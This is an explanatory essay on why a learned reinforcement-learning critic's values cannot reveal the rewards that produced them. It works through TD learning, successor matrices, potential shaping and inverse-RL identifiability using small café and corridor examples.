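# Why a learned value function does not reveal which rewards produced it

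## What a critic learns and what its single number leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a learned function that gives each situation one number, an estimate of the reward still to come. Programs that learn by trial and error use this estimate to judge, long before the final result, whether a move has improved their prospects. The term comes from the engineers Widrow, Gupta and Maitra, who in 1973 contrasted "learning with a critic" with learning from a teacher who supplies the right answers. According to Sutton's 1988 account, Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already using the technique in 1959, correcting its evaluation of one board position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next. In large modern systems, a neural network computes the estimate.

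A trained critic's number is a total, and many different rewards, spread over many different futures, can add up to the same total. So a person who reads the number cannot in general work back to the rewards behind it. Whether further evidence would identify those rewards depends on the kind of evidence and on what "the rewards behind it" means.

### A walk to the café

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the field as a class of methods for sequential decision tasks, in which an agent acts on an environment and the environment responds. One example is a person walking to a café every morning for coffee.

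The state is where the walker is: at home, at the road crossing or in the café. An action is something the walker can do there, such as setting out, waiting, crossing or drinking the coffee. The reward is a number the walker receives at each step, here 10 for the coffee and 0 for everything else. The policy is the rule, possibly random, that the walker uses to choose an action in each state. At each time step at the crossing, this walker waits with probability 1/4 and crosses with probability 3/4. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Here they are all 0 or 1, since crossing always leads to the café and waiting always leaves the walker at the crossing. The discount factor, written γ, is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, and it multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.8, a coffee one step away counts for 8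 and a coffee two steps away for 6.4.

The state value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward under a given policy. For this walker it is 10 in the café, 7.5 at the crossing and 6 at home, as calculated below. The action value Q(s,a) is the same sum if the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. At the crossing, the action value of crossing is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and that of waiting is 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. The state value is the average of these two, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each action: 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 6 = 7.5.

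A value therefore depends on how the walker behaves as well as on the state. The same kerb has a value of 8 for a bolder walker who never waits, even though the coffee is the same.

The critic is a learned estimate of V. Early in training it can be far from the true value, which matters when tracing where a value came from.

### How value travels backwards

The usual way to train a critic is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step from a state s to a next state s′, with reward R along the way, the simplest version makes this change:

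V(s) ← V(s) + α [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The target, R + γV(s′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the state just reached. The whole bracket is the TD error, which is the target minus the old estimate. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the update corrects.

Suppose all three values start at 0, α is 1/2, and the walker happens to cross without waiting on the first three mornings. On the first morning, the step from home to the crossing brings no reward and leads to a state with value 0, so home's value stays at 0. The crossing's value also stays at 0 after the step into the café, for the same reason. When the coffee arrives, the target is 10, so the café's value rises from 0 to 5, halfway to the target.

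On the second morning the step from home again changes nothing. The step from the crossing into the café also brings no reward, but the café now has a value of 5, so the target is 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the crossing's value rises to 2. On the third morning the target for home is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so home's value rises halfway, from 0 to 0.8.

| After morning | Home | Crossing | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
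| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4 | 8.75 |

No step out of home has ever brought a reward, so home's value comes entirely from the estimate at the next state, which came from the estimate at the state after that. Learning from the next estimate is called bootstrapping, and it moves value backwards from the coffee, one state per morning. If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule over many mornings, the three numbers settle at 6, 7.5 and 10.

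The alternative, the Monte Carlo method, waits for the actual outcome. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook compares the two on a drive home from work, where the "reward" on each leg is the minutes it takes and there is no discount. On leaving the highway, the driver expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. The trip from the highway exit ends up taking 23 minutes. With a step size of 1/2, a Monte Carlo update uses the full error of 8 minutes and raises the estimate by 4. A TD update with the same step size can be made before the driver gets home. Its target is the 10 minutes just spent plus the 10 now expected, so the error is 5 and the estimate rises by 2.5.

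Monte Carlo and TD learning both make sensible revisions to the same estimate after the same drive. The Monte Carlo revision uses only measured minutes, but one of the two terms in the TD target is itself an estimate. A critic trained by TD therefore learns about most of its rewards indirectly, through its own estimates of later states.

### The Bellman equation and the count of future visits

Once learning has settled, the values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals its expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. With finitely many states, one line covers them all:

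V = r + γPV

Here V is the column of state values and r is the column of expected immediate rewards. For home, crossing and café, r is (0, 0, 10). P is the table of state-to-state transition probabilities. Both r and P are averages over the policy, so P depends on both what the walker chooses and what the streets allow. Its row for home is (0, 1, 0) and its row for the crossing is (0, 1/4, 3/4). The café's row is all zeros because the walk ends there and the end has a value of zero.

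Moving γPV to the left-hand side gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because γ is below 1 the matrix I − γP has an inverse, and so

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

The inverse looks opaque, but it has a plain meaning. Putting the right-hand side of the Bellman equation into itself over and over produces V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …, and the entries of Pⁿ are the probabilities of getting from one state to another in exactly n steps. The inverse is the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …. Each of its entries is therefore the expected number of visits to one state on a journey that starts from another, with a visit n steps away counting γⁿ. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, call this table the successor state matrix, M, and write the solution as V = MR, with R for the reward. For the walk to the café it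 is:

| Starting from | Visits to home | Visits to crossing | Visits to café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Crossing | 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Café | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1.25 is the sum 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, where the 1 is for being at the kerb now and each later term is the discounted chance of still being there. Each further step of waiting multiplies the term by 0.2, because it has probability 1/4 and a discount of 0.8. Each value is the number of discounted visits to the café multiplied by 10, the reward for a visit. That number is 0.6 from home and 0.75 from the crossing, so the values are 6 and 7.5.

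Blier and colleagues point out that each column of the table is itself a value function, for a reward of 1 in that column's state and 0 everywhere else. They also stress that M does not depend on the reward. Once the discount is set, the policy and the dynamics affect the values only through M, and the reward only through r.

Conventions differ on whether the present state counts as a visit, and mixing them gives wrong numbers. The table above counts it, which fits a reward that comes on leaving a state. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) attaches the reward to the state the agent enters, so its counts begin one step later.

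### One currency

Multiplying M by r loses information because the critic stores only the product, 6, and neither of the factors. Carvalho and colleagues make the general point that a value function replaces individual sequences of rewards with their discounted totals. An agent can look up a total faster than it can simulate the future, but the total is useful only for the question it was computed to answer.

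Some information has gone even earlier, before any summing over time. The 10 in the café might be a coffee worth 10. It might equally be a coffee worth 12 less a price of 2, or a coffee worth 7 and a chat with the owner worth 3. The TD update takes in a single R, so the critic trains in exactly the same way in all three cases. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, observe that a reinforcement-learning value, being a sum of rewards that may be of different types, with costs as negative rewards, comes naturally in "some unitless common currency". (Their paper goes on to argue that brains may not compute values in a common currency by default. Artificial critics of the standard kind have no such alternative.)

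The reward itself also combines two things. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, distinguish the outcome, such as a particular food, from its utility, which is how desirable it is to the animal at the moment. A food pellet is the same outcome to a hungry rat and a sated one, but it has more utility to the hungry rat. They note that reinforcement learning normally collapses the two into one function from states to rewards. So the walker's 10 does not separate "coffee" from "wanted badly today", and the stored value is "divorced from the outcomes themselves", as Daw, Niv and Dayan write in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005).

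### Three questions about where a value came from

After the third morning, the critic's value for home is 0.8. Asking where that 0.8 came from could mean three different things.

The question may be which reward function r makes the Bellman equation hold for the critic's current values. Given the walker's true policy, the true dynamics and the right discount, exactly one r does this for 0.8, 4 and 8.75. It gives −2.4 for leaving home, −2.05 for each step at the crossing, and 8.75 in the café. At home, for instance, −2.4 + 0.8 × 4 = 0.8. This reward function fits the critic perfectly, even though the walker never received the negative rewards, which appear because learning is unfinished.

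A reader may instead want to know which future rewards the estimate includes. The answer is a list of future visits and their weights. Running the same TD update on visits instead of rewards, morning by morning, shows that home's 0.8 consists of 0.08 discounted visits to the café, worth 10 each. The true count is 0.6, so the estimate includes the right reward but counts far too few visits. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, keep a table of this kind for action values, which they call a belief map. They build it during training because, as they show with a small counterexample, it cannot in general be recovered from the finished values.

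The last possible question is which rewards received in training caused the value. Home's value of 0.8 came only from the first morning's coffee, because the second and third had not yet affected it. The first coffee set the café's value to 5, and that value set the crossing's value to 2 on the second morning, which in turn set home's value to 0.8 on the third. The café's value of 8.75 came from all three coffees, with 5 from the third, 2.5 from the second and 1.25 from the first.

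Much of the confusion about what a critic reveals comes from mixing up these answers. With enough training, two of them match the facts. The consistent reward function becomes (0, 0, 10), and the included future becomes 0.6 visits to the café. The historical answer stays separate however long training continues. If the step size stays at 1/2, each new coffee halves the weight of all the earlier ones in the café's value, so a coffee from a month ago contributes practically nothing, even though the value has hardly changed since.

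### What it means for a reward to be identifiable

Two different obstacles can keep an investigator from an answer. One is a shortage of data. For example, an observer who does not know the walker's habits might watch eight decisions at the kerb, see five crossings, and estimate the probability of crossing at 5/8 when it is really 3/4. Watching on more mornings will correct the estimate.

An observer who sees only the total reward in the café will record 10 on every visit, whether the coffee is worth 10 and free or worth 12 and costs 2. Even after a million visits, the observer could not tell which is the case.

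A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if unlimited, exact evidence of that kind would determine it uniquely. More precisely, any two combinations of reward function, discount factor, policy and dynamics that fit the assumptions and would produce identical evidence must also agree on the quantity. A single pair of allowed combinations that would produce the same evidence but differ on the quantity shows that it is not identifiable.

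Under this definition, identifiability depends on the quantity in question, the evidence and the assumptions, so a claim that omits one of them is incomplete. In the café, the total of 10 is identifiable from the observed rewards, but its split is not. A till receipt would show how the total is split. An observer who assumes the coffee is free would also get a unique split, but it would be correct only if the coffee really is free.

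The least evidence we can have from a critic is a list of the exact values of every state. On this walk, the list is 6, 7.5 and 10, and it leaves out the discount, the policy and the streets between the states.

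## What the state values alone leave open

Suppose a second person walks to the same café each morning. She never waits at the kerb, but she dislikes traffic, so each crossing carries a reward of −0.5. With a coffee worth 10 and a discount of 0.8, her value at the crossing is −0.5 + 0.8 × 10 = 7.5, and her value at home is 0.8 × 7.5 = 6. The first walker waits a quarter of the time and does not mind traffic. Once learning is finished, both critics have the same values, with 6 at home, 7.5 at the crossing and 10 at the café.

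The two walkers differ in their habits at the kerb and in the reward for crossing, yet their values agree. By the definition of identifiability, this one pair is enough to show that neither the habit nor the reward is identifiable from the values. The same is true of any table of values, not just these three numbers, because there is always a reward that fits, whatever policy, dynamics and discount an investigator chooses.

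### One matching reward for every choice

Let V be any table of numbers, one for each of finitely many states. Choose any dynamics and any policy, which together give the transition table P, and any γ below 1. Then exactly one policy-averaged reward produces V:

r = V − γPV

This is the Bellman equation with γPV moved to the other side, so no other reward can produce V.

To check that this r produces V, let U be the true values under r. Then U = r + γPU, and V satisfies the same equation because the formula for r is that equation rearranged. Subtracting gives U − V = γP(U − V). Each row of P contains probabilities that add up to at most 1, so multiplying by P cannot increase the largest gap between U and V. That gap is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it must be zero, so U = V.

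The proof holds for any V, whether it is a table of random numbers or the output of a trained critic. Counting the unknowns also shows that the values do not determine the rewards. With three states, the values supply only three equations for thirteen unknowns (three rewards, nine transition probabilities and one discount).

In a corridor with three rooms, very different rewards can produce the same state values. The agent walks from A to B to C and then leaves, and the critic gives the rooms values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The last column of the table shows how much discounted reward each room contributes to A's value.

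| Discount | Route | Rewards at A, B, C | Make-up of A's 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A, B, C | 0, 0, 1 | 0.81 from C |
| 0.5 | A, B, C | 0.36, 0.4, 1 | 0.36 from A, 0.2 from B, 0.25 from C |
| 0 | A, B, C | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.81 from A |
| 0.9 | A straight to C | −0.09, 0, 1 | −0.09 from A, 0.9 from C |

The same state values can come from different rewards. If the discount is 0.9, the only reward is at the far end, and A and B have value only because they lead to it. If the discount is 0, the agent does not look ahead, so every room must have its own reward. If the discount is 0.9 but A leads straight to C, a small penalty in A lowers its value as much as the extra step through B did.

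These differences matter when something changes. If someone opens a door from A to C in the ordinary corridor, and the agent uses it, A's value rises to 0.9 with a discount of 0.9 and rewards of 0, 0 and 1. It rises to 0.86 with the second set of rewards and stays at 0.81 with the third.

The reward r is also an average over the policy, so different rewards for individual actions can give the same state values. At the kerb, the first walker's average reward is 0. A reward of 3 for waiting and −1 for crossing has the same average, since 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0, so it gives the same value of 7.5. But under that reward, he would do best to wait at the kerb forever, for a total of 15.

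Action values would reveal this difference, but they don't fully determine the reward either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even for a known environment and policy, the reward can vary across an action's possible next states without changing the action values, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. The paper also proves that anything computed from action values has the same ambiguity. This includes state values, which are averages of action values weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

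### Does it help that the agent is competent?

The proof allowed any policy, including poor ones, but a trained agent usually performs fairly well under its own reward. Considering only such policies might rule out most of the alternatives.

A theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) suggests otherwise. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour, and the theorem concerns agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, any discount and any function v of the state. Then exactly one reward makes π optimal and v its value function. With λ for the weight of the bonus, and E for the expectation over the next state s′, that reward works out as

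f(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] + λ log π(a|s)

The first two terms are the subtraction from the previous proof, and the last makes the agent prefer the actions that π prefers. So the policy and the values do not constrain each other, even for an agent that behaves perfectly. An observer who knows the whole policy, the dynamics and the discount can still assign any value to each state. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this leaves one free number per state.

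Ordinary agents, which receive no bonus for randomness, need a different construction, and it turns out to be simpler and more damaging.

### A reward under which no action matters

Attach the reward to the move from a state s to the next state s′, and set it to

R(s,s′) = V(s) − γV(s′)

Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the first two rewards is

[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] = V(s₀) − γ²V(s₂)

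In the sum of discounted rewards, the middle terms cancel, leaving V(s₀) − γᵀV(s_T) after T steps. If the path ends, the value there is zero and the total is V(s₀). If it never ends, γᵀV(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, because γ is below 1 and V is bounded. In both cases the agent collects exactly V(s₀), whatever it does and wherever its actions lead.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, this reward is 0 for moving from A to B or from B to C, and 1 for leaving from C. Moving back from B to A gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.171. An agent that goes from A to B, back to A, and then through B and C to the exit receives 0.171 on its second step and 1 on its fifth, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 0.171 + 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.81. An agent that stays in A forever receives 0.081 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.081/(1 − 0.9) = 0.81. Leaving directly from A also gives 0.81.

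The conditions matter because, without discounting, the agent that stays in A would receive 0.81 − 0.81 = 0 at every step, for a total of 0.

Under this reward every action in a state has the same action value, V(s), so every policy is optimal, including one that picks actions at random. V alone therefore does not show whether actions matter. For example, a table of values that climb steadily towards an exit fits both a task in which reaching the exit matters and one in which nothing the agent does makes any difference.

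### Potential shaping

The telescoping reward is a special case of potential shaping, which engineers use deliberately. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where the potential Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve them without further assumptions about the environment.

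This is because the added terms cancel in the same way, leaving −Φ(s) along every path from s. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's value at s by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Starting from a reward of zero everywhere and choosing Φ = −V gives the telescoping reward.

Shaping can also start from a real task in which the agent's true values are V. For any other table of values W, shaping with Φ = V − W changes the agent's values to W without changing the best behaviour. So for every possible table of values, there is a reward that produces that table and motivates the same behaviour.

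If W is zero everywhere, Φ equals the first walker's values of 6, 7.5 and 10. The shaped reward is 0 + 0.8 × 10 − 7.5 = 0.5 for crossing and 0 + 0.8 × 7.5 − 7.5 = −1.5 for waiting. It is 0.8 × 7.5 − 6 = 0 for the step from home, and 0 for the coffee after its shaping term of −10. The average reward at the kerb is 3/4 × 0.5 − 1/4 × 1.5 = 0, so every state has value 0. A critic for this walker would hold three zeros, although crossing is still better than waiting by the original margin of 2. How much the state values vary therefore doesn't show how much choices matter.

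Changing a learner's starting values can also have the same effect as shaping rewards. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its action values. The two make the same updates throughout learning. Under a broad class of policies they also behave indistinguishably, so even a complete record of updates and actions would not reveal which learner received the shaping rewards.

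The guarantee about optimal behaviour holds when the bonus depends on the move the agent actually makes. A reward recorded only by state and action has the action's original destination built into it. In the corridor, the telescoping reward gives 0 for "go right" from A and 0.081 for "stay". If the environment changes so that "go right" leads from A to C, the recorded rewards make going right worth 0.9 and staying a step before going right worth 0.081 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.891. The two actions were equally good under this reward before the change, but now going right is better. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the general point that a shaped reward inferred under one set of dynamics can lead to different optimal behaviour from the true reward under another.

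### A hidden path when the rewards are known

The small counterexample from Yau and colleagues shows that even someone who knows the rewards may be unable to work out the future visits behind a value estimate.

The agent starts at s₀ and moves up to s₁ or down to s₂. It then chooses up or down again, and the episode ends. From s₁, going up gives a reward of 2 and going down gives 1. From s₂, going up gives 1 and going down gives 2. The first move gives no reward, and there is no discounting. The best total reward through either state is 2, so both first moves have an action value of 2, and the value of s₀ is 2. Going up twice and going down twice are both optimal, so the value of s₀ doesn't show which of these paths the agent will take.

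According to their Theorem 1, such after-the-fact explanations are impossible in any environment with more than one optimal policy. This is a little too broad, since two optimal policies may differ only in a state the agent never reaches, in which case both have the same expected path. The counterexample establishes only that no method can recover the path in every case.

The result also depends on the tie. If going down from s₂ gave a reward of 2.1, the value of s₀ would be 2.1, and anyone with the map and the rewards could work out that an optimal agent goes down twice. This makes the result narrower than the proofs above, which need no ties, but it holds even when the investigator knows much more, namely the rewards, the dynamics and the discount.

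Such ties occur in practice. In a standard taxi-driving task, Yau and colleagues compared the belief maps for the agent's best and second-best actions and found two equally good routes.

### Allowing reward only at the end

All these constructions rely on complete freedom to place rewards at every step. For example, suppose an agent with a deadline always takes the best available move and can receive a reward at each step as well as a final one. For any table of values by state and time, one can start at the deadline and work backwards, setting each step's reward to the current value minus the value of the next state. Any value function therefore fits some short-term utility, so finding a utility that fits is no evidence about the agent.

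The situation changes if only the final state can carry utility. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an online post about coherence arguments in AI alignment, analyzes this case for deterministic environments where the agent sees the whole state. With no earlier rewards and no discount, the value of a state before the deadline is the highest value among the states the agent can reach next. The post gives the example of an agent that can move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. If staying is optimal everywhere, each state must be at least as good as all the others, so the utility function must give every final state the same value. If earlier steps can also carry rewards, however, any policy is optimal for some non-trivial reward.

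The post compares this to electric fields. Someone who may place charges anywhere can produce any field, so no field can be ruled out, but in a vacuum, away from the charges, most fields are impossible.

The corridor shows the same contrast for a table of values. If only the last step gives a reward, each earlier value must equal γ times the next one. Without a discount, A, B and C would need equal values, so 0.81, 0.9 and 1 are impossible. With a discount of 0.9 they are possible, because 0.81/0.9 and 0.9/1 both equal 0.9. If B's value were 0.85 instead, the ratios would be about 0.95 and 0.85, and no single discount would fit. An assumption about where rewards can occur therefore rules out some tables of values.

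This test relies on A always leading to B and B always leading to C. Suppose instead that each step has a 1 in 19 chance of ending the episode with no reward. With a discount of 0.95, B's value is 0.95 × 18/19 × 1 = 0.9, and A's value is 0.95 × 18/19 × 0.9 = 0.81. The only reward is still the 1 at C. The values determine only the product of the discount and the chance of continuing, which is 0.9, so any combination of the two with that product fits equally well.

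### Choosing the simplest reward

One could narrow these possibilities by choosing the simplest reward, on the grounds that scientists never consider every theory that fits the data. This appears to work in the corridor. On the ordinary route, the reward is 0.81 − 0.9γ at A, 0.9 − γ at B, and always 1 at C. If "simplest" means "with the fewest non-zero rewards", the simplest choice is γ = 0.9, where the rewards at A and B are both zero. Every other discount gives three non-zero rewards.

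The constant ratio between successive values counts in favour of the single reward, because it would be something of a coincidence for three separate rewards and a discount of 0.5 to produce it. If B's reward had been 0.41 instead of 0.4, the values would have been 0.815, 0.91 and 1, and no discount would have made the rewards at A and B both zero.

But it counts as evidence only for someone who already thinks single rewards are reasonably common and such exact matches are rare. An agent with rewards of 0.36, 0.4 and 1 and a discount of 0.5 has exactly these values. The rule would give the wrong answer for this agent, and the investigator couldn't tell from the table. The rule also requires knowing the route. If the episode may end early, every discount from 0.9 to 1 fits the values with a single reward, and the rule can't distinguish between them.

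Engineers often work hard to avoid sparse rewards, which makes sparsity a questionable default assumption. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes sparse and delayed rewards as a central obstacle and reviews twelve families of methods, many of which supplement the task reward with extra signals along the way. For an agent trained with such signals, preferring the sparsest reward would lead away from the rewards it was actually trained on.

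The result is different if simplicity means the length of the shortest complete description. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this version of simplicity for inferring what people want from what they do. They treat a person as a pair of a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is odd enough. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

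One might expect a preference for simple pairs to exclude such oddities. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the object in question. They consider three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that ignores its input, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does;
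- a planner that seeks the smallest immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward.

A short program can build each degenerate planner-reward pair from the behaviour alone. Any other pair that fits also generates that behaviour when its planner is applied to its reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Similarly, reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward hardly changes the length of the description, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

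The first part of this argument applies to critics almost unchanged. A short program can compute V from a full account of the reward, policy, dynamics and discount, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of V. The account "the discount is 0 and the reward of each state is its value" adds only a few symbols to that description. It is therefore among the shortest accounts for every critic, including one whose agent works towards a distant goal. The problem with signs does not carry over, because a critic's output is by definition a sum of rewards.

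Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible person's account of human wants is well above the minimum complexity. They argue that it must contain detailed information about human biases, that people's judgements of rationality vary, and that nobody has found a simple method despite long efforts. This part of their argument is weaker, because these reasons suggest only that the sensible account is complicated. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible account might still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument may also apply too widely. A physicist could use the same construction to replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, which would come close to the minimum, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

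The conjecture is not needed for learned value functions. If the degenerate account is only about as simple as the true one, simplicity does not settle the choice between them, especially for a small table, where a difference of a few symbols can decide which account is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs further assumptions about which rewards and planners are plausible, and that observation alone cannot supply them. Choosing γ = 0.9 in the corridor takes such an assumption. It is well founded if someone knows that the designers placed a single reward at the exit, but that fact about how they built the task cannot be worked out from the three values.

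## What becomes fixed once the environment, policy and discount are known

The two walkers to the café have critics with identical values: 6 at home, 7.5 at the crossing and 10 in the café. An investigator who also knows the streets, each walker's habits and the discount of 0.8 can tell their rewards apart by subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from the value of the current one. The first walker waits at the crossing a quarter of the time, so the expected value of his next state is 1/4 × 7.5 + 3/4 × 10 = 9.375, and his reward there is 7.5 − 0.8 × 9.375 = 0. The second walker always crosses, so her reward there is 7.5 − 0.8 × 10 = −0.5.

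The formula is still r = V − γPV, but P and γ are now fixed by the agent and its surroundings instead of being free choices. Only one r satisfies it, so V, P and γ together determine the implied reward. The investigator does not have to assume that the agent is good at its task, because P already reflects what the agent does, including its mistakes. Given P and γ, the reward at the crossing depends only on the value there and the values one step ahead, so calculating it does not require a map of the rest of the town.

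### Rewards for single actions

The subtraction gives one reward per state, averaged over the policy, so it cannot separate the first walker from one who gets 3 for waiting and −1 for crossing. Action values can, because Q(s,a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

The first walker's action values are 8 for crossing and 6 for waiting, so the rewards are 8 − 8 = 0 and 6 − 6 = 0. The other walker's action values are 7 for crossing and 9 for waiting, so the rewards are 7 − 8 = −1 and 9 − 6 = 3.

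V does not depend on the reward for an action the agent never takes. The bolder walker, for example, never waits and has a value of 8 at the kerb. Her critic would be the same whether the reward for waiting were −100 or 100. If an investigator also assumes that she chooses optimally, waiting once and then crossing must not beat crossing immediately. The reward r for waiting must then satisfy r + 0.8 × 8 ≤ 8, so r is at most 1.6, but it has no lower limit.

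### When the discount is missing

If the investigator knows P but not γ, each γ gives one candidate reward, V − γPV. These candidates form a straight line that starts at V when γ is 0. Along the corridor's ordinary route, the candidate rewards are 0.81 − 0.9γ, 0.9 − γ and 1.

One known reward picks a point on the line. If A's reward is 0, then γ = 0.81/0.9 = 0.9, and the rewards at B and C come out as 0 and 1. In general, a known reward at state s gives

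γ = (V(s) − r(s)) / (PV)(s)

where (PV)(s) is the expected value of the next state. The formula fails when that expected value is zero. C is such a state, since the agent leaves from there. Its reward is 1 under every discount, so knowing it does not help.

The inferred discount is correct only if the assumed reward is correct. If A's reward is 0.36, the true discount is 0.5, but an investigator who takes A's reward to be 0 gets 0.9, with no sign of an error in the arithmetic. A second known reward provides a check. If A's reward is taken to be 0 and B's to be 0.4, room A gives a discount of 0.9 and room B gives 0.5, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

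Because the chance that an episode ends early is part of the dynamics, knowing P also lets us distinguish it from a low discount, which we could not do from the values alone.

### Critics that are slightly wrong

All this assumes exact values, but a trained critic gives only estimates. If the estimate at each state s has an error e(s) of at most ε in size, the implied reward is off by e − γPe. This error can reach (1 + γ)ε, for example when a state's estimate is ε too high and the estimates for all its successors are ε too low.

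If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever and γ = 0.99, every state has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A critic that is accurate to within 1% can be off by 1 in each state. Because each reward is a small difference between two large numbers, these errors can put the implied reward for a step anywhere from −0.99 to 2.99. The error can be larger than the reward, so even the reward's sign is uncertain.

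Errors in the critic's values have this effect when they differ between neighbouring states. If all the values are too high by 1, the implied reward is off by only 0.01.

Errors also matter less over longer stretches. Along a fixed route, the discounted sum of the implied rewards over n steps is V(s₀) − γⁿV(s_n), because the values in between cancel. In the example, the true sum over 100 steps is 63.4, and a critic accurate to within 1% estimates it with an error of at most 1.37, or about 2%. Such a critic can therefore show that about 63 units of discounted reward arrive in the next hundred steps, but it leaves quite unclear which steps bring them.

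Unfinished learning causes a more systematic error. Adding and subtracting r shows what the subtraction returns for any critic, trained or not:

V − γPV = r − (r + γPV − V)

The bracketed term is the Bellman error, the expected TD error at each state. The implied reward is therefore the actual reward minus the Bellman error. After the third morning, the Bellman error at home is 0.8 × 4 − 0.8 = 2.4. The actual reward there is 0, so the implied reward is −2.4. An investigator who has only V, P and γ can compute the implied reward but cannot separate it into the actual reward and the Bellman error.

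An estimate of the Bellman error would show how far to trust the implied reward. The average squared TD error, which critics are trained to reduce, overestimates the squared Bellman error. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that it equals the squared Bellman error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. Kang's proof concerns a single action with a random outcome, but the same arithmetic applies at the crossing, where the walker's choice makes the next state random. With correct values, his TD error is 0.5 when he crosses and −1.5 when he waits. The squared TD error averages 0.75, although the Bellman error is 0.

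More data of the same kind will not remove the extra term. Kang notes that drawing two independent next states from the same starting state would remove it. A fixed log of past steps does not contain such pairs, but an investigator who can restart a simulator from any state can generate them.

### Starting from behaviour

Most research on recovering rewards starts from behaviour, with no critic to read. The theorem from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* connects that problem to the one that starts from values. For an agent with a bonus of weight λ for random choices (entropy regularization), a policy that never rules out an action and a value function v together determine exactly one reward:

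f(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] + λ log π(a|s)

Behaviour alone is compatible with any value function v, and v alone is not enough to compute a reward for each action, but someone who has both the policy and v can do so.

A count of unknowns in the same paper shows why a policy and a critic together determine the rewards. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards. The policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The remaining n unknowns are the state values, which the critic supplies. For example, with 20 states and 4 actions there are 80 rewards, and the policy supplies 60 independent numbers and the critic the other 20.

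The policy can replace action values here because the agent takes action a in state s with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), so λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing Q as reward plus discounted expected next value and solving for the reward gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. Only this reward is consistent with the given value function, policy, environment and discount.

The proof must also show that this reward produces v. Let the gap at each state be the optimal value under f minus v. Where the gap is smallest, it is at least γ times a weighted average of the gaps at the next states, and so at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the smallest gap cannot be negative. A matching argument shows that the largest gap cannot be positive, so every gap is zero.

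Suppose the first walker is such an agent, with λ = 1 and the same values of 7.5 and 10. With natural logarithms, his reward is 7.5 − 8 + log 3/4 = −0.79 for crossing and 7.5 − 6 + log 1/4 = 0.11 for waiting. Under his policy these average to −0.56, whereas the rewards from plain subtraction averaged 0. The difference of 0.56 is the bonus he receives at each step for being unpredictable at the kerb, which v in the theorem includes. With λ = 2, the rewards become −1.08 for crossing and −1.27 for waiting, so crossing now has the higher reward. An investigator therefore has to find out whether the critic's training target included a bonus, and how large it was.

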